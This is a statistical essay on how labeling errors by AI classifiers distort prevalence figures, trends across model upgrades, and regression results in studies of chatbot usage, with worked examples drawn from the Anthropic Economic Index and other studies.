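| | Warm persona | Neutral persona |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truly social sessions | 200 | 200 |
| Missed | 10 | 70 |
| Wrongly included | 70 | 10 |
| Sessions labeled social | 260 | 140 |
| Apparent share | 32.5% | 17.5% |

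The error rate is 10% in both arms, but the classifier's labels show a 15-point difference that doesn't exist. Precision and recall are both 80% when the arms are combined, which would look reassuring. In the real experiment, precision ranged from 72% to 91% across the categories and recall from 77% to 92%, so those figures alone don't rule out this pattern. Li and colleagues could test for it directly by reporting false positives and missed cases separately for each arm.

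The pattern is unlikely for the labels the researchers checked, though. These labels depend on a user's opening message, which the user writes before the chatbot replies. The researchers assigned personas at random, so the opening messages should be equally hard to label in both arms.

The persona can change how people write later messages. Li and colleagues report that the warm persona increased the variety of users' intentions by 5.8%, based on labels for the whole conversation. Their scheme counts brief responses such as "Yes, please" as socializing, unless system logs show that the message was part of a task. The warm persona is instructed to ask how users feel about the conversation's progress, which could prompt more of these short replies. Some of the extra variety might therefore come from people answering the chatbot's questions while still working on the same task. Labeling a sample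 of later messages from each arm would show how much of the increase comes from these replies.

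## When the classifier or its prompt changes over time

In the experiment with the two personas, one classifier labeled both groups of sessions. Studies that compare two dates often use a different classifier for each date, because AI companies release new models every few months and tend to use a recent one for labeling. The new model may label the same conversation differently, so a published share can rise or fall even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

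Label drift is a change in the labels given to the same content because the classifier model or its prompt changed. The share of conversations with a given label can also change for two other reasons. Users may have started doing something different, which is what a trend is supposed to measure. The conversations may also have become harder or easier to label, even though the classifier stayed the same. Suppose a classifier recognizes coding requests mainly by the code users paste in. If users start pointing an AI agent to a folder of files instead, the same classifier will miss more coding requests.

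Researchers can measure label drift by having the old and new classifiers label the same conversations. This comparison can miss errors on new kinds of content, because both versions may mislabel it in the same way. To find those errors, researchers need reference labels for conversations from the later period.

### Splitting an observed change in two

Let *a* be the apparent prevalence and *p* the true prevalence, with 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one. The formula for apparent prevalence then gives

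*a*₁ = *J*₁ × *p*₁ + (1 − *Sp*₁)

*a*₂ = *J*₂ × *p*₂ + (1 − *Sp*₂)

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting the terms gives

*a*₂ − *a*₁ = *J*₁ × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + [(*J*₂ − *J*₁) × *p*₂ + (*Sp*₁ − *Sp*₂)]

The first term is the true change, shrunk by *J* as before. The part in square brackets comes entirely from changed error rates. Because *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the bracket can also be written as

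(*Se*₂ − *Se*₁) × *p*₂ + (*Sp*₁ − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *p*₂)

These are the additional members that the classifier now finds and the additional non-members that it now wrongly includes.

Suppose tutoring makes up 10% of messages in both periods, but a newer classifier labels the second one:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---:|---:|
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.92 |
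| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Apparent prevalence | 10.7% | 14.6% |

The true change is zero, so the whole rise of 3.9 points comes from the bracketed term. Higher sensitivity adds 0.12 × 10% = 1.2 points, and lower specificity adds 0.03 × 90% = 2.7 points. Readers would conclude that tutoring had grown by more than a third.

The newer classifier has a higher *J* (0.86 instead of 0.77), and a team that cared most about finding tutoring requests would probably have approved the upgrade. Label drift can also hide a real change. If tutoring had fallen from 10% to about 5.5%, the rate measured with the newer classifier would still have been 10.7%.

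Significance tests don't protect against this, because they account only for sampling error. For example, the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reports that users gave Claude more autonomy than three months earlier, with *p* < 0.001. The average rose from 3.38 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an online summary. With a million conversations, even a shift this small is statistically significant, but a new labeling model that applies the scale slightly differently could also produce it.

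### "Directive" conversations in the Economic Index

The Economic Index is the longest published series of this kind, and its labeling model has changed several times. Since the first edition, Claude has sorted conversations into five interaction types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts directive conversations and feedback loops (where the user reports back on the result as needed) as automation, and the other three types (learning, task iteration and validation) as augmentation.

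The share of directive conversations in the Claude app rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. The table also gives the automation share and the model that labeled each sample. The March 2025 figure comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), which summarizes the January 2026 edition. The February 2026 figure comes from the same publisher's summary of the next edition.

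| Sample | Directive | Automation | Labeling model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | Probably older than Sonnet 3.7 |
| March 2025 | – | 42% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| February 2026 | – | 44% | Not named in the footnotes |

The last column is compiled from footnotes. Appel and colleagues name the models that labeled the March and August samples in the September 2025 edition, and Anthropic names the one for November in the January 2026 edition. The first edition came out on February 10, 2025, two weeks before Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, so an older model presumably labeled its sample.

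Anthropic's overview of the data releases lists a model for most of them, such as "Opus 4.5/4.6" for March 2026, but it's unclear whether this refers to the model that labeled the conversations or the models people were using. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the November sample, defines every variable but doesn't identify the labeling model or prompt version. The footnotes about the model changes don't mention the prompt either, so readers can't tell from them whether its wording also changed.

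### Relabeling the August conversations

Appel and colleagues checked one of the model changes by having the older Sonnet 3.7 relabel the August conversations. They found 45% automation, compared with 49% under Sonnet 4. Because the conversations were the same, the 4-point difference comes from the change of model.

This makes it possible to split the change since March without knowing either model's error rates:

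- change in users' conversations, both samples labeled by Sonnet 3.7: 45% − 42% = 3 points
- change of labeling model, both times on the August sample: 49% − 45% = 4 points

More than half of the published 7-point rise therefore came from the new labeling model, assuming the prompt was the same. The figures are rounded, so the exact split is uncertain. Appel and colleagues conclude from the check only that directive use still rose significantly under the older model. That is consistent with a 3-point rise, but the headline figures make the rise look more than twice as large.

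The check also affects the finding that automation exceeded augmentation on the Claude app for the first time in the September edition. With Sonnet 4 as the classifier, 3.9% of conversations fit neither pattern, which leaves about 47% for augmentation. With Sonnet 3.7, automation was 45%, so it would have exceeded augmentation only if more than 10% of conversations had fit neither pattern. Augmentation would therefore probably still have been more common with the older model, as it was in every other sample.

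Appel and colleagues argue that the rise in the directive share reflects real changes in behavior because it appears across a wide range of occupations. This is good evidence against a shift toward tasks that people have always delegated, but weak evidence against label drift, since a model that applies "minimal back-and-forth" more broadly would raise the directive share in every occupation at once.

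### The fall between August and November

By November, automation had dropped back to 45%. Anthropic suggests that product changes may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Claude could now create files, remember earlier conversations and use Skills, a feature for customizing workflows. But Sonnet 4.5 had also replaced Sonnet 4 as the labeling model. Anthropic notes this in a footnote, adding that the effects of such changes "tend to be modest". In discussing the drop, it doesn't report a rerun like the one for August.

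The one measured effect of changing the classifier, 4 points, is as large as the reported fall in automation. If Sonnet 4.5 applies the categories as Sonnet 4 did, automation really fell by 4 points. If it applies them as Sonnet 3.7 did, automation was 45% in both months. The published figures are compatible with both, and with a larger fall if Sonnet 4.5 labels more conversations as automation than Sonnet 4 did.

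The directive share fell by 7 points, more than automation as a whole, so feedback loops must have grown by about 3 points, from roughly 10% to 13% of conversations. A conversation in which a user asks for an email and then requests a shorter version could plausibly be either type, so part of the decline in the directive share may reflect a change in how the model separates the two. The August rerun doesn't show whether this happened, because Appel and colleagues published its result only for automation as a whole.

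Another possibility is that fewer students were asking for explanations, because August falls in the school holidays in many countries. The later rise in augmentation offers a rough check. It came mainly from task iteration, not learning, which is hard to reconcile with students returning to class.

A shift toward longer-term Claude users could also have contributed to the fall, but it can't account for much of it. In February 2026, 38.1% of conversations by people who had joined within the past six months were directive, compared with 29.4% for longer-term users, according to Business Data Solutions. If the gap was similar in 2025, longer-term users' share of conversations would have had to grow by about 80 percentage points in three months to produce a 7-point fall.

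Changes in how people use Claude are hard to separate from changes in how Claude labels their conversations, because the two tend to happen together. When Anthropic releases a new model, both users and the labeling system switch to it. If the new model needs fewer corrections, users' behavior will change in the same sample as the labeling.

The January edition repeats the earlier figures of 27% and 39%, which suggests the older samples kept their original labels. Relabeling the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5, or the November ones with Sonnet 4, would show how much of the fall was real.

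### Changes to the index in 2026

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, but Anthropic doesn't name the labeling model in the footnotes to the March edition. It does report another break in the series there, a switch from the 2010 to the 2019 version of the occupation codes. The same task can count toward a different occupation under new codes. This could explain some of the rise in management tasks, from 3% to 5% of conversations in the app, although Anthropic attributes the rise to analytical work and replies to customers.

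The comparison of longer-term and newer users in that edition is more reliable than the trend. Both groups come from the same week, so a change of labeling model between editions can't have caused the 8.7-point gap in directive use. The classifier could still make different errors for the two groups.

Content also changed, especially in the traffic that developers send through Anthropic's API. Claude Code, a coding agent, came to make up a large share of this traffic. It splits one job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task. Anthropic reports that automation fell sharply in this traffic while augmentation rose only slightly, which implies that more requests fit neither pattern. This would happen if categories written for conversations don't suit fragments of an agent's work, so the fall in automation doesn't necessarily mean that businesses were delegating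 less.

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with a continuous one, reported the results by month, and combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The main text gives no new figure for the share of directive conversations.

Combining chats and Cowork sessions could change the directive share even if behavior and labels stayed the same. Suppose 32% of chats and 60% of Cowork sessions are directive. If Cowork makes up a tenth of the total, the combined share is 34.8%. Anthropic publishes one dataset for chat and Cowork conversations together and another for the programming interface, but a comparison with the 2025 figures would need data for chats alone.

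Continuous sampling makes label drift easier to detect. If Anthropic records the day it switches models, a sudden jump in the labels on that day is a warning sign. With one week of data every few months, the same jump looks like part of a gradual trend. But seasonal events can also cause jumps. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

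In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still gave June 26 as the date of its last update.

### ChatGPT's non-work share

Chatterji and colleagues avoided label drift by labeling their whole study period with one model. The share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and that rise can't be due to a switch to a newer model that labeled work messages differently.

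The classifier's ordinary errors remain, and they probably make the measured change smaller than the true one. Its error rates could also have changed because the messages did, for example if people at work began sending shorter requests with fewer clues. But this effect would have to be very large to explain the trend. With the sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 95% assumed earlier, a reported work share of 47% corresponds to a true share of about 65%. If the true share had stayed there, sensitivity would have had to fall from 70% to about 39% to produce the reported 27%. A change in writing habits seems unlikely to cause such a large drop in a year.

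Using one model also doesn't correct for changes in which messages are available. The study excluded deleted conversations, and if the researchers drew the sample at the end of the period, users had a year longer to delete the oldest conversations than the newest. If users had deleted 20% of their non-work messages from June 2024 but only 5% of their work messages, the true non-work share that month would have been about 57% instead of 53%, and the rise about 16 points instead of 20.

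The study also covers only consumer accounts. If employees moved from their own accounts to employer-provided ones, the work share would fall even if they used ChatGPT for work as much as before. The figure would then be a poor measure of how people use ChatGPT overall, although every label could be correct.

### Models, prompts and repeated runs

The August rerun compared two models from the same company. Their results differed by a net 4 points, but many more labels may have changed. For example, Sonnet 4 could have moved 12% of conversations into automation and 8% out of it. These changes would largely cancel in the total, but they might not within one occupation or country.

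Models from different companies can disagree a good deal, as the 11 models in Neagu and colleagues' study did. A study by He and colleagues found that newer models don't always agree better with people. A research team that upgrades its classifier can therefore make its new labels hard to compare with its old ones without getting better labels.

Some changes to the prompt make little difference, such as the "uncertain" option that Chatterji and colleagues tried for work use. Changes matter more when they clarify how to label a common type of conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson's annotators disagreed about exchanges like "Hi", and adding one sentence to the prompt on how to treat them could have changed up to a fifth of the labels in their sample.

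Running the same model and prompt twice also changes some labels, but this has much less effect on the overall share when there are many conversations. Suppose 100,000 of a million conversations are borderline, and each has an even chance of either label on each run. The random differences nearly all cancel out, so the share of conversations in the category typically varies by less than 0.02 percentage points between runs. A new prompt that puts all the borderline conversations in the category would raise that share by 5 points.

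Repeated runs are a poor test of whether a trend is reliable, because a classifier can give almost the same labels on every run and still differ systematically from the one that replaces it.

### Keeping a series comparable

The simplest remedy is to keep using the same model and prompt, which is called pinning the version. This has no drawbacks at first, but the classifier gradually becomes outdated and may not recognize new products or slang. Researchers also can't benefit from better models. Outside researchers depend on the provider, which may retire the old model. Some providers let one model name refer to whichever version is newest, so a team can change its classifier without noticing. Researchers can avoid both retirement and unnoticed changes by keeping their own copy of a model with downloadable weights.

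Another option is to relabel every earlier sample whenever the classifier changes. This need not be expensive. At the 2024 price that Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, processing five samples of a million conversations each would cost about $2,400, though a larger model could cost many times more. A harder problem than cost is that the old conversations may no longer exist, because companies delete logs under their retention policies and users delete their own. Relabeling only the conversations that remain replaces label drift with a selection problem, as in the example of deleted ChatGPT messages.

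An overlap sample, which both versions label, requires much less; the August rerun was an example. If two versions disagree on 20% of conversations, the margin of error for the difference between the shares they report is about 2 percentage points with 2,000 conversations and 0.3 with 100,000. Nobody needs to read the conversations, so privacy rules don't prevent this. But the company has to do it while it still has the old model and the logs. Afterward it can delete the text and keep only the counts.

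The measured difference between classifiers can change with the true prevalence, so researchers shouldn't subtract it from later results as if it were constant. In the tutoring example, the newer classifier's figure is 3.9 points higher when the true prevalence is 10%. At a prevalence of 30%, with the same error rates, its figure is 5.7 points higher (31.8% instead of 26.1%). Labeling an overlap sample from each period shows whether the difference is stable. Errors in these adjustments also add up over several model changes.

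Researchers can't tell from an overlap sample like the August rerun which version's estimate, 45% or 49%, is closer to the share that careful readers would find. To find out, they need to test each new version on a fixed set of human-labeled conversations before using it. On the earlier test set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them tutoring requests, the newer classifier in the example would find 12 more of the true requests and wrongly include 27 more of the other messages. The researchers would see both the improvement and the added errors before publishing a 3.9-point rise.

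A set like this is expensive to label, and someone must have permission to keep and read the conversations. Public conversations need no such permission, but using them relies on the transport assumption. The set also becomes less representative over time. Messages from 2024 include few agentic sessions, so a classifier could keep the same score on them for years while getting worse on current traffic. Adding newly labeled conversations in each period solves this, provided researchers report scores for the old and new conversations separately. If they combine the scores, a drop could mean either that the classifier got worse or that the new conversations are harder to label.

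## How labeling errors distort associations between variables

Many studies of chatbot conversations test whether two things go together, such as vague prompts and unhelpful replies. They often use regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with an explanatory variable while holding other variables (controls) fixed. A classifier may supply the outcome, the explanatory variable or a control, and the effect of its errors depends on which.

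TeBlunthuis, Chan and Hase (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, described how labeling errors can bias regressions when software sorts large collections of text, a method called automated content analysis. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Hard Labels* that even highly accurate labels can bias a regression if the errors are related to the explanatory variables.

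Labeling errors can hide a real association, but they can also create or exaggerate one. Researchers sometimes assume that the errors are conservative, meaning that they can only hide an association. Morabito and colleagues, for example, wrote that their classifier's errors would only have obscured the effect they found. This assumption is safe only under narrow conditions, which differ between outcomes, explanatory variables and controls.

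### Errors in the outcome

Call the labeled value minus the correct value the error. In a linear regression,

estimated slope = true slope + slope of the error on the explanatory variable

If the outcome is a numerical score and the errors are random, the last term is zero on average, so the estimate is less precise but not biased. If the outcome is yes-or-no and sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, the estimated slope is Youden's *J* times the true slope, as with differences between percentages.

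If the error rates vary with the explanatory variable, the measured association can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Suppose a chatbot completes 80% of tasks in short conversations and 60% in long ones, a true difference of −20 points. In short conversations, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so the measured success rate is 74%. The table shows results for different classifier error rates in long conversations.

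| Sensitivity, long | Specificity, long | Apparent success, long | Apparent difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 58% | −16 points |
| 70% | 90% | 46% | −28 points |
| 90% | 50% | 74% | 0 |
| 90% | 40% | 78% | +4 points |

The errors in the first and third rows are conservative, because they shrink or hide the true difference. Those in the second row exaggerate it, and those in the fourth reverse it. The errors in the last two rows could occur if the classifier often missed unsolved problems in long conversations.

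The study of advice-seeking by Baek and colleagues shows how much an association can depend on who labels the outcome. They used a language model to extract features of each prompt, such as how specific it was, and grouped the prompts into six styles. Their main finding concerns prompts that are typically long but contain little usable information. Chatbots gave a direct answer to 19% of these, compared with 67% of prompts in a baseline style. Two people and the model labeled the replies to 25 baseline prompts and 30 uninformative ones:

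| Labeler | Direct answers, baseline | Direct answers, uninformative | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First annotator | 92% | 93% | +1 point |
| Second annotator | 100% | 43% | −57 points |
| Model | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

Baek and colleagues write that the contrast reproduces under both annotators, but the first annotator's labels in this table show no contrast. They attribute this to the annotator reading the instructions loosely. When that annotator labeled the replies again under a stricter rule, kappa between the annotator's labels and the model's rose from −0.02 to 0.33. The evidence is more consistent for another outcome, whether the reply discussed features that a buyer can check in advance, such as price. Both annotators found such discussion less often in replies to uninformative prompts, by 11 and 30 points.

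### Errors in the explanatory variable

Suppose tutoring conversations average 20 messages and other conversations average 8. A researcher who sorts conversations by the classifier's labels compares two mixed groups, because each contains some conversations that belong in the other. If the errors have nothing to do with length, then

apparent difference = (precision + share of "not tutoring" labels that are right − 1) × true difference

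Precision depends on how common the category is, so the same classifier can distort results slightly in one study and severely in another. The table uses the tutoring classifier's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%.

| True prevalence | Precision | "Not tutoring" labels that are right | Apparent difference (true: 12 messages) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 83% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 64% | 98% | 7.4 |
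| 1% | 14% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

If tutoring were the outcome, the difference would shrink by a quarter in every row. When tutoring is the explanatory variable and has a prevalence of 1%, its association with length shrinks by almost nine-tenths. A study may find little connection between a rare behavior and anything else simply because its labels have low precision.

These errors can also create an association where none exists. Suppose half of all conversations are long, and 10% of both long and short conversations are tutoring. The classifier correctly labels 80% of tutoring conversations of either length, but it also labels as tutoring 2% of the short conversations that aren't tutoring and 8% of the long ones that aren't. Long conversations would then make up 61% of those labeled as tutoring and 48% of the rest.

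With three or more categories, labeling errors can reverse a comparison between two of them even when the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a chatbot succeeds in 90% of writing requests, 62% of advice requests and 60% of information requests. If a fifth of the conversations labeled as information requests are really writing requests, information requests will appear to succeed 66% of the time, more often than advice requests.

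### Errors in a control

Controlling for a variable is meant to remove confounding, which arises when that variable affects both the explanatory variable and the outcome. Uninformative prompts might get fewer direct answers because they tend to concern topics on which chatbots rarely answer directly. Baek and colleagues therefore controlled for topic, using labels from a language model.

A control measured with error removes only part of the confounding, and how often people disagree with each other about the labels doesn't affect how much it removes. They nevertheless argue that errors in the topic labels don't threaten their main finding, because topic is only a control and the model disagrees with people about as often as people disagree with each other. They conclude that the labels should still account for the same differences between topics.

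In an invented example, 500 prompts concern personal decisions and 500 are general requests. Chatbots directly answer 70% of the personal prompts and 20% of the general ones, regardless of the prompt's style. Uninformative prompts make up 10% of the personal group and 60% of the general group. A fifth of the topic labels in each group are wrong.

| Prompts compared | Direct answers, uninformative | Direct answers, other | Gap |
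|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, no control | 27% | 55% | −27 points |
| Truly personal decisions | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Truly general requests | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Labeled personal decisions | 40% | 65% | −25 points |
| Labeled general requests | 22% | 38% | −16 points |

A linear regression that controls for the labels would estimate a gap of about 20 points. Although the labels are 80% accurate, controlling for them removes less than a third of the confounding, so the estimate is too large.

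In the real study, topic labels are least reliable for "Other & General", the group that matters most to the association between topic and uninformative prompts. Uninformative prompts make up 40% of that group but only 3% of prompts about personal decisions, and the group contains about 42% of all uninformative prompts. In the test sample, the first annotator agreed with six of the model's 14 "Other & General" labels and assigned six of the other prompts to creative work and media.

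Baek and colleagues also repeated the comparison within each of the seven topic groups and found gaps of 19 to 54 points. The groups come from the same labels, so each is still a mixture of topics, as in the last two rows of the table. The comparison therefore does not hold topic fixed, although they present it as doing so by construction.

The result for direct answers probably holds despite labeling errors, because the effect is so large. Baseline prompts received direct answers 45% to 71% of the time, depending on the labeled topic. If style made no difference, mislabeling topics like these could hardly lower the rate for uninformative prompts to 19%.

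They also report that chatbots did not reliably ask more clarifying questions after uninformative prompts (8.1%, compared with 6.7% at baseline). This result is less secure, because leftover confounding of a few percentage points could hide a real increase. Vague prompts with personal details did draw more clarifying questions (11.9%). Confounding by topic is a smaller concern there, because this style is most common among prompts about relationships and emotions, which the model labeled almost perfectly.

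Errors in a control variable also distort estimates of how much of an association that variable explains. Anthropic found in June 2026 that work conversations mapped to better-paid occupations used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The types of output Claude produced, such as apps or explanations, accounted for about 44% of this relationship. A classifier assigned the output types. If its errors are random, adjusting for its labels removes too little of the relationship, and the true share is probably higher than 44%.

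### Two variables from the same labeler

When one model estimates both variables, it may make related mistakes about them. Suppose the two sets of estimates are equally reliable, and let *λ* be the share of their variation that reflects real differences between conversations. Let *ρ* be the true correlation and *c* the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

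apparent correlation = *λρ* + (1 − *λ*)*c*

Assuming that errors are conservative means assuming that *c* is zero. If *c* is larger than *ρ*, the errors raise the correlation. Two variables with no true connection would appear to correlate at 0.24 if *λ* were 0.7 and *c* were 0.8.

In the June edition of the Economic Index, a classifier estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Anthropic reports a correlation of 0.87 between the two estimates. Users who write at a higher level may well receive replies at a higher level. But the classifier could also assign a high level to any text about law, even if it is easy to read, and so overestimate both the prompt and the reply. If it labels the two together, its estimate for one could also influence its estimate for the other.

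The formula can be turned around to find what would produce 0.87:

| Real share of the variation (*λ*) | Smallest error correlation that could give 0.87 | True correlation if the errors are identical |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | None needed | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Shared errors hardly affect the correlation if the estimates are very reliable. If the estimates are only moderately reliable, a correlation as high as 0.87 is impossible without shared errors, because independent errors would have lowered it. The true correlation is probably strong in either case, but without a measure of reliability, 0.87 is weak evidence of its exact size.

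Anthropic also reports that Claude's replies are about one year above the prompts on average. Errors shared by prompts and replies distort this difference less, because they cancel in the subtraction. If the classifier overestimates a legal question and its answer by two years each, the gap stays the same. An error that affects only the replies would not cancel. Anthropic suggests that some of the gap may reflect register, since prompts are often terse and Claude tends to reply in polished prose.

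Two changes would reduce shared errors in the reading levels. Researchers could give the classifier prompts and replies separately, so that it rates each without the other. Baek and colleagues did something similar by giving their model only the reply when it labeled the outcome. Researchers could also calculate one of the levels from word and sentence length, which would give it errors of a different kind.

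A second correlation in the June edition avoids part of the problem. Across types of output, Claude's average autonomy, which a classifier rates from 1 to 5, correlates at 0.68 with the median number of tokens. Software counts the tokens, so the classifier can't make the same mistake about both variables. Random errors in the autonomy ratings also largely cancel, because each average covers many conversations.

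The classifier could still rate long outputs too high by treating length as a sign that Claude made more decisions, and these errors would inflate the correlation. The comparison also covers only about 30 types of output, so a few extreme ones, such as apps, could strongly affect the result. Even so, 0.68 is easier to interpret than 0.87, because only one of the two variables behind it is an estimate.

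### Satisfaction by topic

Chatterji and colleagues compared satisfaction across topics, using model labels for both the explanatory variable (topic) and the outcome (satisfaction). GPT-5-mini labeled the topic of each message, and GPT-5 judged from the user's following messages whether the interaction was good, bad or unknown. The ratio of good to bad interactions was more than 7 in Self-Expression, 2.7 in Technical Help and 1.7 in Multimedia.

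People who labeled satisfaction for Chatterji and colleagues hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.13). The ranking of topics can still be informative, because purely random labels would give every topic about the same ratio. The fourfold difference suggests that the classifier detects something that differs between topics, though this may not be satisfaction.

Self-Expression includes greetings and role play, where a user's warm reply may just continue the conversation. In Multimedia, a user who writes "make the sky darker" may be refining a picture they like, but the message resembles a complaint. Suppose that in each topic, 60 of 1,000 users are satisfied, 20 are dissatisfied and 920 express neither, so the true ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is three to one. The table shows how a few errors among the 920 could make the measured ratios differ between the topics.

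| Topic | Neutral messages labeled good | Neutral messages labeled bad | Good | Bad | Apparent ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-Expression | 80 | 0 | 140 | 20 | 7.0 |
| Multimedia | 0 | 15 | 60 | 35 | 1.7 |

In each topic, fewer than 9% of the neutral messages are mislabeled, and the ratios nearly match the published ones. The ranking therefore supports the claim that follow-up messages sound more positive after casual conversation than after image requests. It is weak evidence that ChatGPT serves people better in casual conversation, and topics with similar ratios could easily swap ranks. The finding that Asking messages go better than Doing messages is better supported, because users' own ratings also favor Asking.

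Chatterji and colleagues add that the high ratio for Self-Expression is consistent with that topic's growth. But the connection between ratio and growth is doubtful across topics, because Multimedia had the lowest ratio and still grew from 2% to just over 7% of messages.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured on a large scale how often labeling errors cause problems like these. The paper uses "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, whether or not anyone intended it. The term comes from *p*-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

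They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science datasets. The tasks included finding hate speech, judging whether a joke was funny, and classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left- or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to GPT-4o.

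Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each regression with human labels and again with each set of model labels, 1.4 million regressions in all, and compared the conclusions. The label was always the outcome variable. They had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the labeling was probably easier than it would be for ordinary conversations.

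The table gives false positives as a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. It gives missed and reversed differences as shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed a significant difference. The overall risk weights the two groups equally.

| Labels | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
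| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Missed differences were the most common error, as the conservative view would predict, but that view can't explain the false positives. Random labels produced false positives for 8% of hypotheses and GPT-4o's labels for 26%, so many of GPT-4o's labeling errors must have been related to the groups under comparison. Larger models missed fewer real differences but produced about as many false ones as the smallest Llama model.

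Some of these false positives may be real differences that narrowly missed statistical significance with the human labels. Baumann and colleagues note that the human result is itself an estimate. The false positive rate approached 70% when the human result's *p*-value was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but false positives also occurred when it was far from the threshold.

Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference and its direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

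### What predicted the errors

Baumann and colleagues ran another regression to see what predicted wrong conclusions. The predictors together explained only about 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, so most errors remained hard to predict. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for more than half of the explained variation, the labeling task for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10%, and the accuracy of the labels for 8%.

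The overall risk was as low as 5% for humor but above 65% for some models classifying political ideology or factual accuracy. The risk was no lower for tasks on which people agreed more. More accurate labels lowered the risk on average, but in one task a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen because the F1 score counts errors regardless of which group they fall in.

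Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions were least reliable when the *p*-value from the model labels was near 0.05. Researchers can check for this even if they have only model labels. But a tiny *p*-value offers little protection, because the study also found false positives among highly significant results.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but their labels still bias regressions. Wang and Li had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B label 2,974 online comments for hate speech, then estimated how its frequency differed between platforms. The typical error, measured against estimates from human labels for the same comments, was 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Estimates from human labels for only 300 of the comments, with no model labels, had an error of 5.2 points.

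For 4,271 reports of protests and similar events, the models did better, with a typical error of 3.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 5.2 from 450 human labels. The error from human labels would shrink as people labeled more texts, but the models had already labeled every text, so their error could shrink only with better labels or a correction that uses some human ones.

### Choosing a model or prompt to get a result

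A researcher who wants a particular answer can try several models and prompts and report only one. Baumann and colleagues counted how often at least one of their combinations would have produced a given wrong conclusion:

| Wrong conclusion | Share of hypotheses where at least one combination produced it |
|---|---:|
| A significant difference where human labels showed none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where human labels showed one | 98.1% |
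| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%. A reviewer would probably have accepted any of those models.

The number of attempts explains part of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations. If each had an independent 3% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%. For at least 96% of hypotheses, some combination also gave the right conclusion, so finding a combination that supports a conclusion is not evidence for or against it.

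They also found that the style of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, were not much safer on average. This is consistent with the results above, because two prompts of the same style can still lead to opposite conclusions about a particular hypothesis.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before labeling and report the results from every combination they try. A skeptical reader can also relabel public conversations to see whether an association holds, but only the company can relabel private logs. It could publish the same regression using labels from several models and prompts without releasing any conversations.

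## Correcting estimates with a small set of human labels

Relabeling a corpus with several models shows whether a result depends on the labeler, but not which labels are right. To find that out, people have to label some of the conversations, but they don't need to label the whole corpus. Researchers can combine a calibration sample, where every item has both a human and a classifier label, with the classifier's labels for everything else.

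### Working backward from the error rates

The formula for apparent prevalence predicts what a classifier will report when the true prevalence is known. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, writing about medical screening tests in 1978, solved it for the true prevalence instead:

corrected prevalence = (apparent prevalence + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The numerator is the apparent prevalence minus the false positive rate, and the denominator is Youden's *J*. In the rare-category example, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 and reported a prevalence of 1.18%. The corrected estimate is (1.18% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.2%, which matches the true prevalence.

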